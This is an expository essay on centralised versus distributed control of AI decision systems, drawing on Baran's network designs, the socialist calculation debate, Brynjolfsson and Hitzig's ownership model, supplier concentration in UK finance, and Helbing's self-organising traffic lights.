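# Centralised and distributed control of AI decision systems

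## What it means for AI decisions to be central or distributed

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise banks, governments and individuals on decisions, and sometimes make the decisions themselves. Control is centralised when a single system handles all decisions of one kind, and distributed when many separate systems each handle a share and react to one another. People debated the same choice before AI, for example between planned economies and markets, or between one telephone exchange and a mesh of lines. The choice matters more with AI because one system can serve millions of users at once, so the arrangement affects how widely a mistake spreads and who can correct it.

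A decision system is an AI system that recommends decisions to people (decision support) or makes them itself. Under central control, one system, or one body in charge of it, makes the decisions for everyone it serves. Under distributed control, many systems each make some of the decisions and affect one another, as traders in a market do, with none in charge of all. Thermostats in separate houses are not a distributed system because they don't affect one another. Each decision system, together with the people who run it, is a node. The definition includes people because a recommendation that an official can ignore is quite different from an order that software carries out.

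### The grain-reserve example

Suppose 100 countries each keep a grain reserve, and a national agency in each country decides every week how much to release. Releasing grain lowers food prices now but leaves less for the next bad harvest. The agencies also affect each other, because grain is traded across borders. If one large holder releases grain, the world price falls and its neighbours have less reason to release theirs. Prices rise everywhere if many agencies hold back at once.

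In the central version, all 100 agencies send their stock levels, harvest forecasts and local prices to one AI system. The system computes a plan for the whole world and returns the amount each agency should release, which the agency then releases. One body runs the system and can change it. In the distributed version, each agency has its own AI system, gives it the country's data and acts on its answer. No system controls another. They interact only through the world price, trade and any forecasts the agencies choose to publish.

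A little notation helps. Write dᵢ for what agency i knows about its own country, sᵢ for the signals that reach it from outside (the world price, say) and xᵢ for the amount it releases. The central version is a single function of everybody's data:

(x₁, …, x₁₀₀) = F(d₁, …, d₁₀₀)

The distributed version is a hundred separate functions:

xᵢ = fᵢ(dᵢ, sᵢ)

Between them lies a case that the words "central" and "distributed" tend to hide:

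xᵢ = f(dᵢ, sᵢ)

Here every agency decides for itself, on its own data, but all of them use the same function f. A hundred agencies that each bought their own software would be in this position if all that software sent its questions to the same AI model.

### Baran's three networks

Much of the vocabulary for how control is arranged comes from telecommunications. In *On Distributed Communications*, a memorandum for the American research institute RAND, the engineer Paul Baran (1964) looked for a network that could keep working after an enemy attack. In a centralised network, every station connects to one switching centre, like the points of a star. A decentralised network links the centres of several such stars to form a larger star. A distributed network is a mesh in which each station connects to its neighbours and no station ranks above the rest.

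In everyday speech, people call almost anything that lacks a single centre "decentralised". In Baran's sense, a decentralised network still has hubs, and losing a hub cuts off the stations connected through it. Five regional systems that each decide for twenty grain agencies would be decentralised in this sense. Control would be distributed globally but central within each region, so the right label depends on the scale.

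Baran also measured the benefit of a mesh by simulating attacks on a grid of 324 stations. He counted as survivors only the undamaged stations that could still reach the largest connected group. He measured the amount of connection by the redundancy level, which is the number of links divided by the smallest number that would join all the stations. At a level of about three, the network lost almost no stations beyond those destroyed outright, even under heavy attack. But when each pair of stations had three routes fixed in advance, the network lost a lot of its capacity even if its parts were only slightly unreliable. So most of the robustness came from being able to pick a new path after the damage, and spare links were worth much less without that ability.

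Baran's stations relay messages without deciding anything about their content, so the result has limited bearing on decisions. A fully distributed network of cables can still carry every question to one model in one building.

### Five layers

For this reason, the question of whether a decision system is central needs a separate answer for each of its layers. The five most important layers are the model, the data, the computing, the authority to act, and ownership. As a rough test, any of these layers is central to the extent that one change in it alters decisions everywhere. The test gives the following results for the grain agencies.

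| Layer | Central version | Distributed version | Own software, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: the trained program that turns information into advice | One | A hundred different ones | One |
| Data: what the model gets to see | Everything, pooled | Each agency's own, plus public signals | Each agency's own, plus public signals |
| Computing: the machines that run the model | One operator's | Each agency's own | The supplier's |
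| Authority to act: who settles how much grain to release | The system | Each agency | Each agency |
| Ownership: who can change the model or switch it off | The body in charge | Each agency, for its own | The supplier, for everyone |

In the arrangement in the last column, the supplier could change a hundred decisions overnight with one update, even though the arrangement is distributed if judged by the number of agencies or the laws under which they act. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a forum where the UK's central bank meets industry, record a similar concern among members that outside vendors change their products at short notice and leave financial firms little say. Some members added that failures can coincide even where the underlying models differ, because firms share other dependencies. Agencies using different models could therefore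 still fail together if all the models ran in the same data centre.

The layers can also differ in the other direction. If the agencies download an "open-weight" model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy freely, and run it on their own machines, they still share one f, including any mistakes it contains. But no supplier can alter it without their knowledge, and any agency can refuse an update. If a single owner instead keeps identical copies of the system in a hundred countries, the copies protect the service against a fire or a severed cable, but not against a bad decision by the owner.

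### What "world brain" can mean

The most centralised arrangement is the world brain, a single AI system whose judgement most of the world's important decisions depend on. The phrase predates AI and originally meant something milder. The English novelist H. G. Wells used it in *World Brain* (1938), a collection of essays and lectures, for a permanent world encyclopaedia. Its editors would collect knowledge from every university and research institution, compare and summarise it, and send the results to schools, ministries and newspapers. Wells wanted microfilm copies kept in places as far apart as Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa so that no war could destroy it. He was already distinguishing between layers of centralisation when he told an audience in 1937 that the encyclopaedia "would centralise mentally but perhaps not physically."

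Wells dreaded what he called a "knowledge dictatorship" and wanted universities to keep their autonomy. But he also hoped for an intellectual authority "sufficient to control and direct our collective life". He was rather vague about how an encyclopaedia would direct anything if its readers stayed free to disagree with it.

In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen instead expects people and computers on the web to grow into a "global brain" that nobody commands. The mechanism is stigmergy, an unintended form of collaboration in which agents act on a shared environment and the traces they leave guide others. When people search and click, for example, they unintentionally help the web match pages to questions. PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* describes how researchers model this process as a network in which problems and opportunities travel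 between agents along weighted links. A link gains weight whenever an agent benefits from what arrived along it.

That rule works without a centre, but one can still form. Links that prove useful get stronger, and a few of them may carry most of the traffic. Roughly this happened in web search, where Google has about 92% of search activity, according to the philosopher Susan Schneider's *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024).

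Schneider brings language models into the picture with an argument in four premises.

- AI becomes "hyperintelligent", a category that includes "savant" systems, which far outdo people at some things and fail at others. Present language models already qualify.
- At least one such system becomes a global brain: it has an integrated, worldwide presence online, adapts as its parts interact, and includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines.
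- People become nodes of that system by exchanging information with it in both directions, for which a phone is enough.
- If all this holds, those people are part of a global brain, which is also the conclusion.

Schneider takes the claims about hyperintelligence and about people as nodes to be true already. Whether a global brain exists yet is harder to tell, in Schneider's view, because such a system could have hidden capacities; failing that, it is likely within five to ten years. Most of the weight therefore rests on that premise. Even a reader who grants it learns little about who is in control, because the definition covers both a "leashed in" global brain, which an organisation controls, and an "autonomous" one, which forms goals of its own. Schneider's worry is that the leash may not hold. Services from rival companies interact in ways that none of the companies designed, and no single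 firm or government has the power to control the whole. (Schneider's nodes, incidentally, include anything that supplies information, down to a camera on a beach. A node in a distributed decision system has to decide something.)

The idea has since spread beyond academic philosophy. In *The God Test*, reviewed in Undark (2026), Robert Wright asks readers to take seriously the idea of a global brain whose neurons are both people and AIs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that the AI industry as a whole was building "a brain for the world". He described it as highly personalised, which sounds more like an adviser for each person than a ruler.

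These writers use "world brain" to mean different things. It can be a shared store of knowledge that people consult before making their own decisions. It can be an emergent network, whose results come from many interactions that nobody directs. Or it can be a single decision-maker, which is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton and is the kind of central control that the complexity scientist Dirk Helbing has warned against. Arguments go wrong when they switch between these meanings. Fear of tyranny, for example, is a serious objection to a single decision-maker but a weak one to a shared store of knowledge, and the complaint that nobody is accountable for the outcome applies best to the network.

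Distributed decision-making can become central without any change in the technology. If a hundred grain agencies consult the same store of knowledge and always follow its suggestions, their decisions are in effect made centrally, regardless of each agency's legal authority.

### How concentrated AI supply is in late 2026

No single AI system makes decisions for the whole world. However, more than a billion people use AI, and three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models. Some of the best official figures on dependence come from British finance, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, survey those firms about their use of AI.

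The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey in which 118 firms named their main outside suppliers. The top three model suppliers made up 44% of all model suppliers named, up from 18% in 2022. Over the same period, the top three's share rose from 25% to 33% for data and fell slightly to 73% for cloud computing (renting machines in someone else's data centre). The Bank's next survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), had 196 respondents. The top three accounted for 79% of reported relationships for cloud and computing and 54% for access to models, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

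The two surveys differ in their samples and in how they describe their counts, so the exact size of the increase is unreliable. The direction of change for models is more believable, given how far the share had already risen by 2024. Neither survey counts decisions, so a supplier that many firms use for drafting emails could score as high as one whose model prices their loans.

In the 2026 survey, firms also reported that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems they rated as highly important. While 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, only 24% did so for bought-in systems, and most relied instead on contracts and the vendor's assurances. Many firms called their cloud suppliers both critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. An alternative supplier is of limited use to a firm that can't switch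 when it needs to, a problem similar to that of Baran's fixed routes.

Lewis Silkin reports that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Most of the agents make recommendations, and a person decides. Fewer than one firm in ten used or planned to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. In British finance in 2026, computing is thus fairly concentrated and models are increasingly so, but authority over final decisions is still widely dispersed.

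The state has also begun to regulate the supplier layers. According to the trade association techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, the UK designated Amazon's cloud business AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle as "critical third parties" on 10 July 2026, which put companies outside finance under the supervision of financial regulators for the first time.

Some evidence suggests that no single supplier dominates. OpenAI's technology lay behind half of the AI uses at the world's 50 largest banks one year and a third the next, according to figures from the benchmarking company Evident in Computer Weekly's *Banks reduce reliance on OpenAI as strategies mature*. But OpenAI's lost share went largely to Anthropic and Google, so the banks still relied on the same small group of suppliers. Small British firms show a similar pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI together took over four-fifths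 of their AI spending (54.1% and 27.3%), according to data from the card provider Capital on Tap cited in TechRadar's *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic*. More than a quarter of the firms buying AI paid at least two suppliers, and Capital on Tap's chief executive said that the balance between suppliers could flip within three months.

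## Whether one system can know enough to decide for everyone

One system can decide well for everyone only if it has the relevant part of what everyone knows. Economists have long disagreed about whether any central body could get that knowledge, in what is known as the socialist calculation debate. AI has reopened this debate. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which AI weakens the main arguments against central control.

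### The socialist calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not allocate its resources efficiently. When the state owns all the factories and machines, nobody trades them, so they have no market prices and planners cannot tell which use of them is worth most. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself. Lange proposed that the board find the right prices by trial and error, raising a good's price when it ran short and lowering it when a surplus built up. He later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and thought a computer could solve the equations for prices in under half a second, according to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay defending markets.

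Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that such equations need data that no planner has. He accepted that a body of experts might gather most scientific knowledge in one place, but was more concerned with "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as who has a machine standing idle or which ship is sailing half empty. In a grain agency, it might be an official's knowledge that the wheat in one silo is damp and has to move within two weeks. Statistics leave out such facts because they lump together things that differ in location and quality, so a planner would see the damp wheat only as so many tonnes of wheat. The facts also change daily, and Hayek thought economic problems arise only because of change.

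The person on the spot still needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek argued that prices provide this information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. In the notation of the grain-reserve example, the price is part of sᵢ, and it condenses into one number much of what agency i needs to know about the other 99. Hayek thought it easier to send people the little outside information they need than to send everything they know to a centre.

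A central body can make a decision even when the relevant knowledge is scattered. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives the examples of elections and auctions, in which a central body collects votes or bids from many people and computes the result. Hayek's argument therefore needs more than scattered knowledge, and his essay contains two separate obstacles. First, some knowledge does not transfer, because nobody can put it into a form that a central office could use, or because it is out of date by the time it arrives. Second, the knowledge that does transfer may be more than a single mind can process, and Lange's computer helps only with this second obstacle.

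*An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) points out that neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that central planning is impossible in principle, so it is worth asking how far AI reduces each obstacle.

### A model of managers and headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig start with two local managers and a headquarters, for example two cafés and the company whose brand they share. Each café has an asset, such as its premises and ovens. Under central ownership, headquarters owns both assets. Under local ownership, each manager owns one. The parties go through three steps:

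1. They agree on who owns the assets.
2. Each party decides how much to invest in the business, at its own cost. A manager might study the tastes of the neighbourhood, for example. Nobody can write a contract that specifies this effort, so it depends on what the manager expects to gain.
3. They produce and divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could have joined.

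Ownership matters because it determines what each party could earn without the others. A manager who owns the café could earn more alone, so gets a bigger share and has more reason to make an effort. In the model, the managers cannot team up without headquarters. A manager's share under the Shapley value is therefore 1/2 of what the manager adds alone, plus 1/6 of what the manager adds with only headquarters, plus 1/3 of what the manager adds when everyone takes part.

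The business's coordination gain λ (at least 1) is the factor by which effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs all the assets together. Its local autonomy α (between 0 and 1) is the share of that effort's value that a manager can achieve without headquarters.

Let v be the value of a little extra effort by a manager who works with headquarters and one café. Central ownership rewards this effort with λv/6, because headquarters brings both cafés to the partnership, while the manager alone has nothing. Local ownership rewards it with v/6 + αv/2. The term for everyone together is the same in both cases. Managers therefore try harder under central ownership if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

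λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the assets. So when the condition holds, all three parties invest more under central ownership, and the surplus (the value of the output minus the cost of the investments) is larger. This is Proposition 1. If α is 0.5, for example, the condition requires a coordination gain above 2.5.

Proposition 2 adds Hayek's first obstacle by giving each manager local knowledge that nobody else can own and without which that manager's café produces nothing. Headquarters then can't use the second café when only the first manager cooperates, so λ no longer affects the comparison. Headquarters has the same incentive under either arrangement, but managers who own their cafés keep their fallback and try harder. Local ownership is therefore better, however large the gain from coordination would be.

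According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, AI makes much of this knowledge transferable. AI systems can turn paper archives into searchable data, learn experts' habits from transcripts of their work and find patterns that no person could. Once the knowledge can be transferred, headquarters can own both it and the café, and Proposition 1 applies again.

Proposition 3 deals with limited processing. There are now N managers, and headquarters can process only K of their assets in time to coordinate them. If the managers are alike, central ownership produces the larger surplus whenever

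λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The factor N/K appears because headquarters owns everything but achieves the coordination gain on only K assets. In the grain-reserve example, the reserves are the assets, and the body that runs the central system is headquarters. An agency's investment is the work it puts into learning about local harvests and markets. Suppose that α is 0.5 and that the system can deal with only ten of the 100 countries each week. The threshold is then

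(100/10) × (1 + 0.5 × 101/99) ≈ 15.1

If the system can deal with all 100 countries, the threshold falls to about 1.5. The table also includes a middle case and a column for agencies that can achieve much more on their own.

| Countries the centre can process (K) | Threshold for λ if α = 0.5 | Threshold for λ if α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to keep raising K. They write that models in 2025 could already read hundreds of pages at once, and that some could read a couple of thousand and look up facts in much larger stores of information.

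The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Below the threshold, central ownership can still be better if the extra investment by headquarters outweighs the managers' weaker effort. This proposition therefore leaves open whether the agencies should keep control when the coordination gain is 10 and K = 10.

The formula is also hard to apply, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ or α for any real industry. They assume that λ is the same whether headquarters coordinates two assets or a hundred, which they admit is a strong assumption. I think the model's lack of an equivalent to Hayek's price is a more serious problem. Its managers can coordinate only through headquarters, whereas users of tin adjust to one another through the price, without a headquarters. For the grain agencies, λ should include only what the centre adds to the coordination that the world price already provides.

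### Evidence from shops and factories

Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from retail. In the 1980s the American cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," its co-founder Debbi Fields said. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and managers at the centre chose what each store stocked and in what quantities. Meanwhile, the share of US retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter by 2017. The share of the four largest retailers rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

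The two company histories show fairly directly how software can take decisions away from local managers. The market shares are weaker evidence, since a large chain can still leave many decisions to its shop managers, and chains grow for other reasons, such as cheaper bulk buying. Most of these changes happened before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list the effect of AI adoption on who makes decisions within firms as a question for future research.

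Factories provide a closer test. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, a US Census Bureau working paper, compares data from 2010 and 2015 on more than 25,000 manufacturing plants. Using predictive analytics (software that forecasts from data) was associated with delegating fewer decisions to the plants. This is a correlation, and some firms may have bought the software because they already wanted tighter control. Stable industries were among those that used it most, which fits Hayek's view that local knowledge matters most when things change.

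Other technology has had the opposite effect. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, studied firms in the US and seven European countries. Better information technology, such as planning software for plant managers, was associated with more autonomy for managers and workers. Communication technology, such as data networks, was associated with less autonomy. AI can do either job, helping a plant manager analyse a problem on the spot or summarising reports from every plant for headquarters.

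Firms that adopt AI also seem to become flatter. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,100 US public firms that cut layers of management after adopting AI. But a firm that removes middle managers can pass their decisions up or down, so it doesn't necessarily become more centralised.

### Whether knowledge moves to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why decisions might stay local. AI trained on past data tends to do worst on rare cases, where a person on the spot may judge better. Signals take time to travel, so a drone may have to act before a distant controller could reply. Even contracts between machines are incomplete, so whoever meets a situation they don't cover may need the right to act on it. Laws can require human oversight or keep data within a country, and people may prefer a human judge to pass sentence.

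Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, and they cite experiments in which a single AI agent matched or beat a team. They allow that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods. This is a large exception for grain agencies, because countries keep reserves for rare and turbulent years.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to the chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that knowledge can also move away from the centre. In a franchise, much of the hard-to-copy skill is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local work often follows a manual. AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts that used to require a large company, so the owner might no longer need the company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect the need for coordination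 to favour central control where assets depend heavily on one another.

In the model, Goldfarb's argument amounts to a rise in α, which has a limited effect. With K = 100, the table shows that raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the threshold only from 1.5 to 1.9. Goldfarb's example of online platforms is a stronger challenge to the model. Shopify gives small sellers shared tools for payments and logistics but leaves business decisions to them, so they get some of the benefits of coordination without central ownership. However, if all the sellers rely on one supplier's AI model, the AI layer has become more centralised even though authority has moved outwards to the sellers.

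Defenders of Hayek doubt that the knowledge can be transferred to a central system at all. In a Wall Street Journal report quoted by DBx (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately by those who acquired it through their work". The Cosmos Institute essay describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a client asks for more time on a loan. She cannot list the cues she is responding to, and anyone who records the meeting has to decide beforehand which details matter. But arguments about what machines cannot learn have a poor record. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that theory could not replace, but the essay concedes that cars now drive themselves.

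A more modest objection is that moving knowledge takes work. In *Context Engineering*, cpwalker, who works in legal AI, points out that knowledge in the model is either stuck with the manager or fully usable by headquarters, with no loss and no upkeep. cpwalker gives the example of a start-up that accepted risky contract terms early on to win customers. An AI system that learned from all its old contracts would treat those terms as normal. Someone who remembers why the company signed them has to choose what the system should see, and keep choosing as the business changes.

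On this view, coordination gains shrink by a factor that depends on how good the transferred knowledge is. If half the gain were lost, the grain agencies' threshold with K = 100 would double to about 3. cpwalker concedes that the argument fails if experts can train their changing, firm-specific judgement into the models themselves. The evidence that the gains shrink is mostly one practitioner's experience, but the mechanism is plausible and yields a prediction. *The Headless Firm* (2026) makes a similar prediction that AI should favour larger firms where knowledge is stable, as in logistics, and outside specialists where it goes out of date quickly, as in medicine and law.

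All three propositions also compare only economic surplus, so a central system could pass their test and still be the worse choice. The model leaves out breakdowns at headquarters, misuse, and software errors that reach all 100 agencies at once. Its threshold of 1.5 is therefore the same for a system that fails once a century and for one that fails every month. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss the concentration of political power, but they don't include it in the formulas.

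### Whether people tell the centre the truth

People may hide knowledge they could easily share. If the central grain system asks countries with large stocks to release more, each agency has a reason to report less grain than it has, and a better model doesn't help if its inputs are false. Satellite images could expose a false harvest report, but they show much less about what is inside a silo.

Economists have designed rules that reward honest reporting. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so a bidder cannot gain by naming a false value. Groves mechanisms extend the idea by charging or paying each participant according to how their report affects everyone else. They work only under certain conditions, chiefly that money can compensate for any outcome. Under such a mechanism, a hundred governments would have to put a price on hunger at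 home and pay whatever the formula required. In a market, an agency that buys grain backs its claim of need with money, which discourages exaggeration but favours rich countries over hungry ones.

A recent simulation shows how hard it is to test fairly whether one system can know enough to decide for everyone. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) generated artificial economies with 150 sectors and compared two kinds of market with a planner whose data on demand contained errors. A loss score combined eleven kinds of failure, including unmet needs, inequality and corruption. The planner's average loss was about 0.10, against 0.27 for the better market.

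Fernández Salguero warns that the design favoured the planner. Only the planner used the table of which inputs each industry needs. In a typical economy, about 41% of sectors had no firm, and the planner's score for rights violations was fixed at zero. A separate test found that penalties made exaggerated reports unprofitable, but it covered only one pattern of lying and did not show that honesty was a better strategy than other lies or lying as a group. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether real planners would beat real markets.

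### Whether preferences exist before people choose

Even honest people can report only what they already know about themselves. In his 1982 note *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, the economist James Buchanan argued that people form preferences by making choices, rather than having a complete set beforehand, so even an all-knowing designer could not work out in advance what a market would produce. The economist Peter Boettke similarly denies, in MEI's *Artificial intelligence will not allow us to centrally plan the economy* (2026), that the economy is a system of equations that enough computing power could solve.

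The Cosmos Institute essay illustrates the point with the Walkman, Sony's portable cassette player. Sony's surveys found no demand for a player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway in 1979, and people discovered that they wanted it. The example only partly supports distributed control, because Morita was at the top of a large company and overruled the rest of it. The market left Sony free to try the product and customers free to refuse it. A central system could also run trials, but it would have to allow experiments that it expected to fail.

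Buchanan's argument depends on a strong view of free will, in which nobody can know a free choice in advance. It also shows only that a planner could not reproduce the market's result, not that the planner's result would be worse. The argument matters more for some decisions than others. Demand for a new gadget may not exist until someone sells it, whereas people's need for bread next month is fairly easy to predict.

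These arguments are strongest against a planner that replaces markets altogether. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the weaker claim that AI will move many more decisions towards the centre, and in the published abstract of their chapter they claim only that powerful AI "can shift" control in this way. A reader who commented on the Cosmos Institute essay similarly argued that an economy can become dramatically more centralised without anyone planning all of it. The grain agencies might well be able to use one system for routine weekly releases long before they could trust it with a harvest failure unlike any in its data.

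## When local controllers beat a central one, and when they do not

Even a central system with all the relevant knowledge must act on it before it goes out of date. The same problem arises in machines and road networks, where a controller on the spot often reacts better than a distant one. But local controllers can interfere with each other, and then a planner who sees the whole network may do better.

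### Control loops and delay

A control loop is a cycle of measuring, deciding and acting. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and then reads the temperature again. Repeated measurement lets a controller correct its mistakes, so even a crude rule can work well if the measurements are frequent and up to date.

The same rule can cause trouble if the measurements are old. Suppose that the world price of grain is $10 a tonne too high. Every week a controller releases enough grain to close the gap it sees, or buys grain back if the price is too low. Write e(t) for the gap in week t, d for the age of the measurement in weeks, and k for the share of the measured gap that the controller tries to close:

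e(t + 1) = e(t) − k × e(t − d)

If the controller tries to close the whole gap (k = 1), the gap develops like this:

| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh data | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data one week old | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Data two weeks old | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −20 | −10 | 10 | 30 |

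With data one week old, the controller keeps releasing grain after the price has reached the correct level, and the price swings up and down forever. With data two weeks old, the swings grow. Smaller corrections let the swings die out but take longer to correct the price. The swings die out only if k is below 1 with one-week-old data, and below about 0.62 with two-week-old data.

Gathering and combining data delays a central controller more than distance does, since a message can cross the planet in a fraction of a second. *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems* points out that this delay can make a central controller less efficient even when its computer solves the problem in real time. How much the delay matters depends on how fast conditions change. Ten seconds could ruin the timing of a traffic light, but would make no difference to a grain agency that decides once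 a week.

The calculation can also be too hard. If 81 junctions each have two possible settings, there are about 2.4 × 10²⁴ combinations for a single moment, and the best choice now depends on the choices that follow. Finding the best schedule for a network of traffic lights is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to find it in reasonable time for a large network.

### Helbing's argument

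Helbing (2015), in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, accepts that central control can solve some problems well, but argues that distributed control can do better where conditions vary strongly, are hard to predict and cannot be optimised for in real time. A central plan then relies on a forecast that has already turned out wrong, while a local controller can respond to current conditions around it. *BioLogistics and the Struggle for Efficiency* (2010) adds that an overloaded centre may ignore information that turns out to be important.

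In another 2015 essay, *Responding to complexity in socio-economic systems*, Helbing expects that rule by a "wise king", a superintelligent machine with all the world's data, will become less feasible over time. As people connect more systems, the number of possible interactions grows faster than the volume of data, and much faster than computing power. He proposes instead to divide a system into modules with fewer links between them, let each module adapt to its own conditions, and design the rules by which they interact so that they produce a good overall result.

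Helbing gives no measurements of these growth rates, so the prediction is hard to check. The difficulty of computing the best plan is also a weaker argument for local control than it seems, because a central system only needs a better plan than local controllers would produce, and it can use shortcuts as they do. More connections make the task harder for local controllers too, because each of them then depends on more neighbours. Helbing grants that a hierarchy can be efficient when its parts and the links between them rarely fail.

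### Traffic lights that set their own times

Traffic lights are Helbing's best-developed example. Cities usually calculate traffic-light schedules in advance for typical situations, such as a Monday morning or the end of a football match. But *Economics 2.0* (2013) notes that the number of vehicles waiting at a light varies by about as much as its average. The schedule is therefore best for a situation that hardly ever occurs.

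Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, let every junction decide for itself. Sensors count the approaching vehicles, and the junction forecasts how many it could serve in the near future and how long that would take. It then computes a priority for each street:

priority = vehicles expected ÷ (switching time + green time needed)

The street with the highest priority gets the green light. Suppose ten cars on a single-lane side street need another 20 seconds of green, which gives a priority of 10/20 = 0.5. On a two-lane main road, 20 cars also need 20 seconds, plus up to 10 seconds for changing the lights and later changing them back. The main road's priority is therefore at least 20/30 ≈ 0.67, so it gets the green light even though cars are still waiting on the side street.

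If the main road is busy, this can happen repeatedly, and the queue on the side street keeps growing. Lämmer and Helbing therefore added a second rule. A street joins a waiting list when its expected queue passes a critical size, which shrinks the longer the street has waited. The junction serves the streets on that list first. In their test of a single junction, they aimed to serve every street within 120 seconds on average and 180 seconds at most.

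They compared these rules with a fixed 120-second cycle in a simulation of that junction. The priority rule alone beat the fixed cycle in light traffic, but failed once traffic used more than about 60% of the junction's capacity. The waiting list alone kept the queues under control but always did worse than the fixed cycle. The two together produced shorter queues than the fixed cycle at every level of traffic.

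The second rule matters even more in a network. Lämmer and Helbing show two linked junctions whose local rule works well at each junction alone. Once connected, each junction keeps the light green for an empty street, which holds back traffic the other could have served, and the queues grow without limit. The combined rules kept the same network stable.

They also simulated a grid of nine by nine junctions with roads of different lengths and widths. Local control kept queues clearly shorter than fixed cycles did until about 18,700 vehicles an hour entered the network, at which point neither method could handle the traffic. The lights fell into a common rhythm without a central controller because each one reacted to the groups of cars that its neighbours released.

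The fixed cycles were a weak baseline because they started at random times at different junctions, so drivers got no planned "green waves". A later simulation of central Dresden was a better test because it compared Helbing and Lämmer's method with a modern adaptive controller that did include green waves. Their method made travel times shorter and less variable. The area had 13 junctions with traffic lights, according to Our World's *Green Idea*. Waiting at red lights fell by 56% for buses and trams, 36% for pedestrians and 9% for cars and trucks.

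Thunig, Kühnel and Nagel found that the 2008 method, as published, did not work for realistic scenarios. They had to extend it to handle several lanes per signal, short periods of overload and minimum green times. Local control has nevertheless been tested on real streets. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Real-Time Adaptive Traffic Signal Control for Urban Road Networks* (2013) describes a pilot at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, where each signal set its own timing from incoming traffic and its neighbours' expected outflow.

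None of these comparisons tests local control against a central controller that replans the whole network every few seconds. The lights in Lämmer and Helbing's network are also distributed in only some of the layers described earlier. Every junction uses the same rule, written by the same designers (xᵢ = f(dᵢ, sᵢ) in the notation of the grain-reserve example), and serves the same goal of less waiting. The study therefore supports leaving moment-to-moment decisions to local controllers, but offers little evidence about controllers that different owners design for different purposes.

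### When local decisions add up badly

Even grain agencies with a shared goal could overcorrect the price if each ignored the others. Suppose the price is $10 too high, and all 100 agencies have up-to-date data showing this. If each releases enough grain to close 3% of the gap, together they try to close 300% of it, and the price ends up $20 too low. If they then buy grain back by the same rule, it ends up $40 too high. No agency can tell from its own data alone that these cautious responses add up to too much.

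Better information and timing would solve that problem, but they don't help when the agencies' goals conflict. The standard example comes from the English economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 described two roads between the same two towns. In the modern version, the first road always takes one hour. The second is shorter but narrow, and takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it.

The second road never takes longer than the first, so every driver chooses it. Then x = 1, and everyone needs an hour. If a planner instead sends a share x down the second road, the average time is

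x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = x² − x + 1

The average travel time is lowest at x = 1/2. Half the drivers then take an hour and the other half take 30 minutes, so the average falls from 60 minutes to 45. Drivers who choose for themselves miss this saving even though they know everything they need to know, because each of them slows down the others on the second road and has no reason to care.

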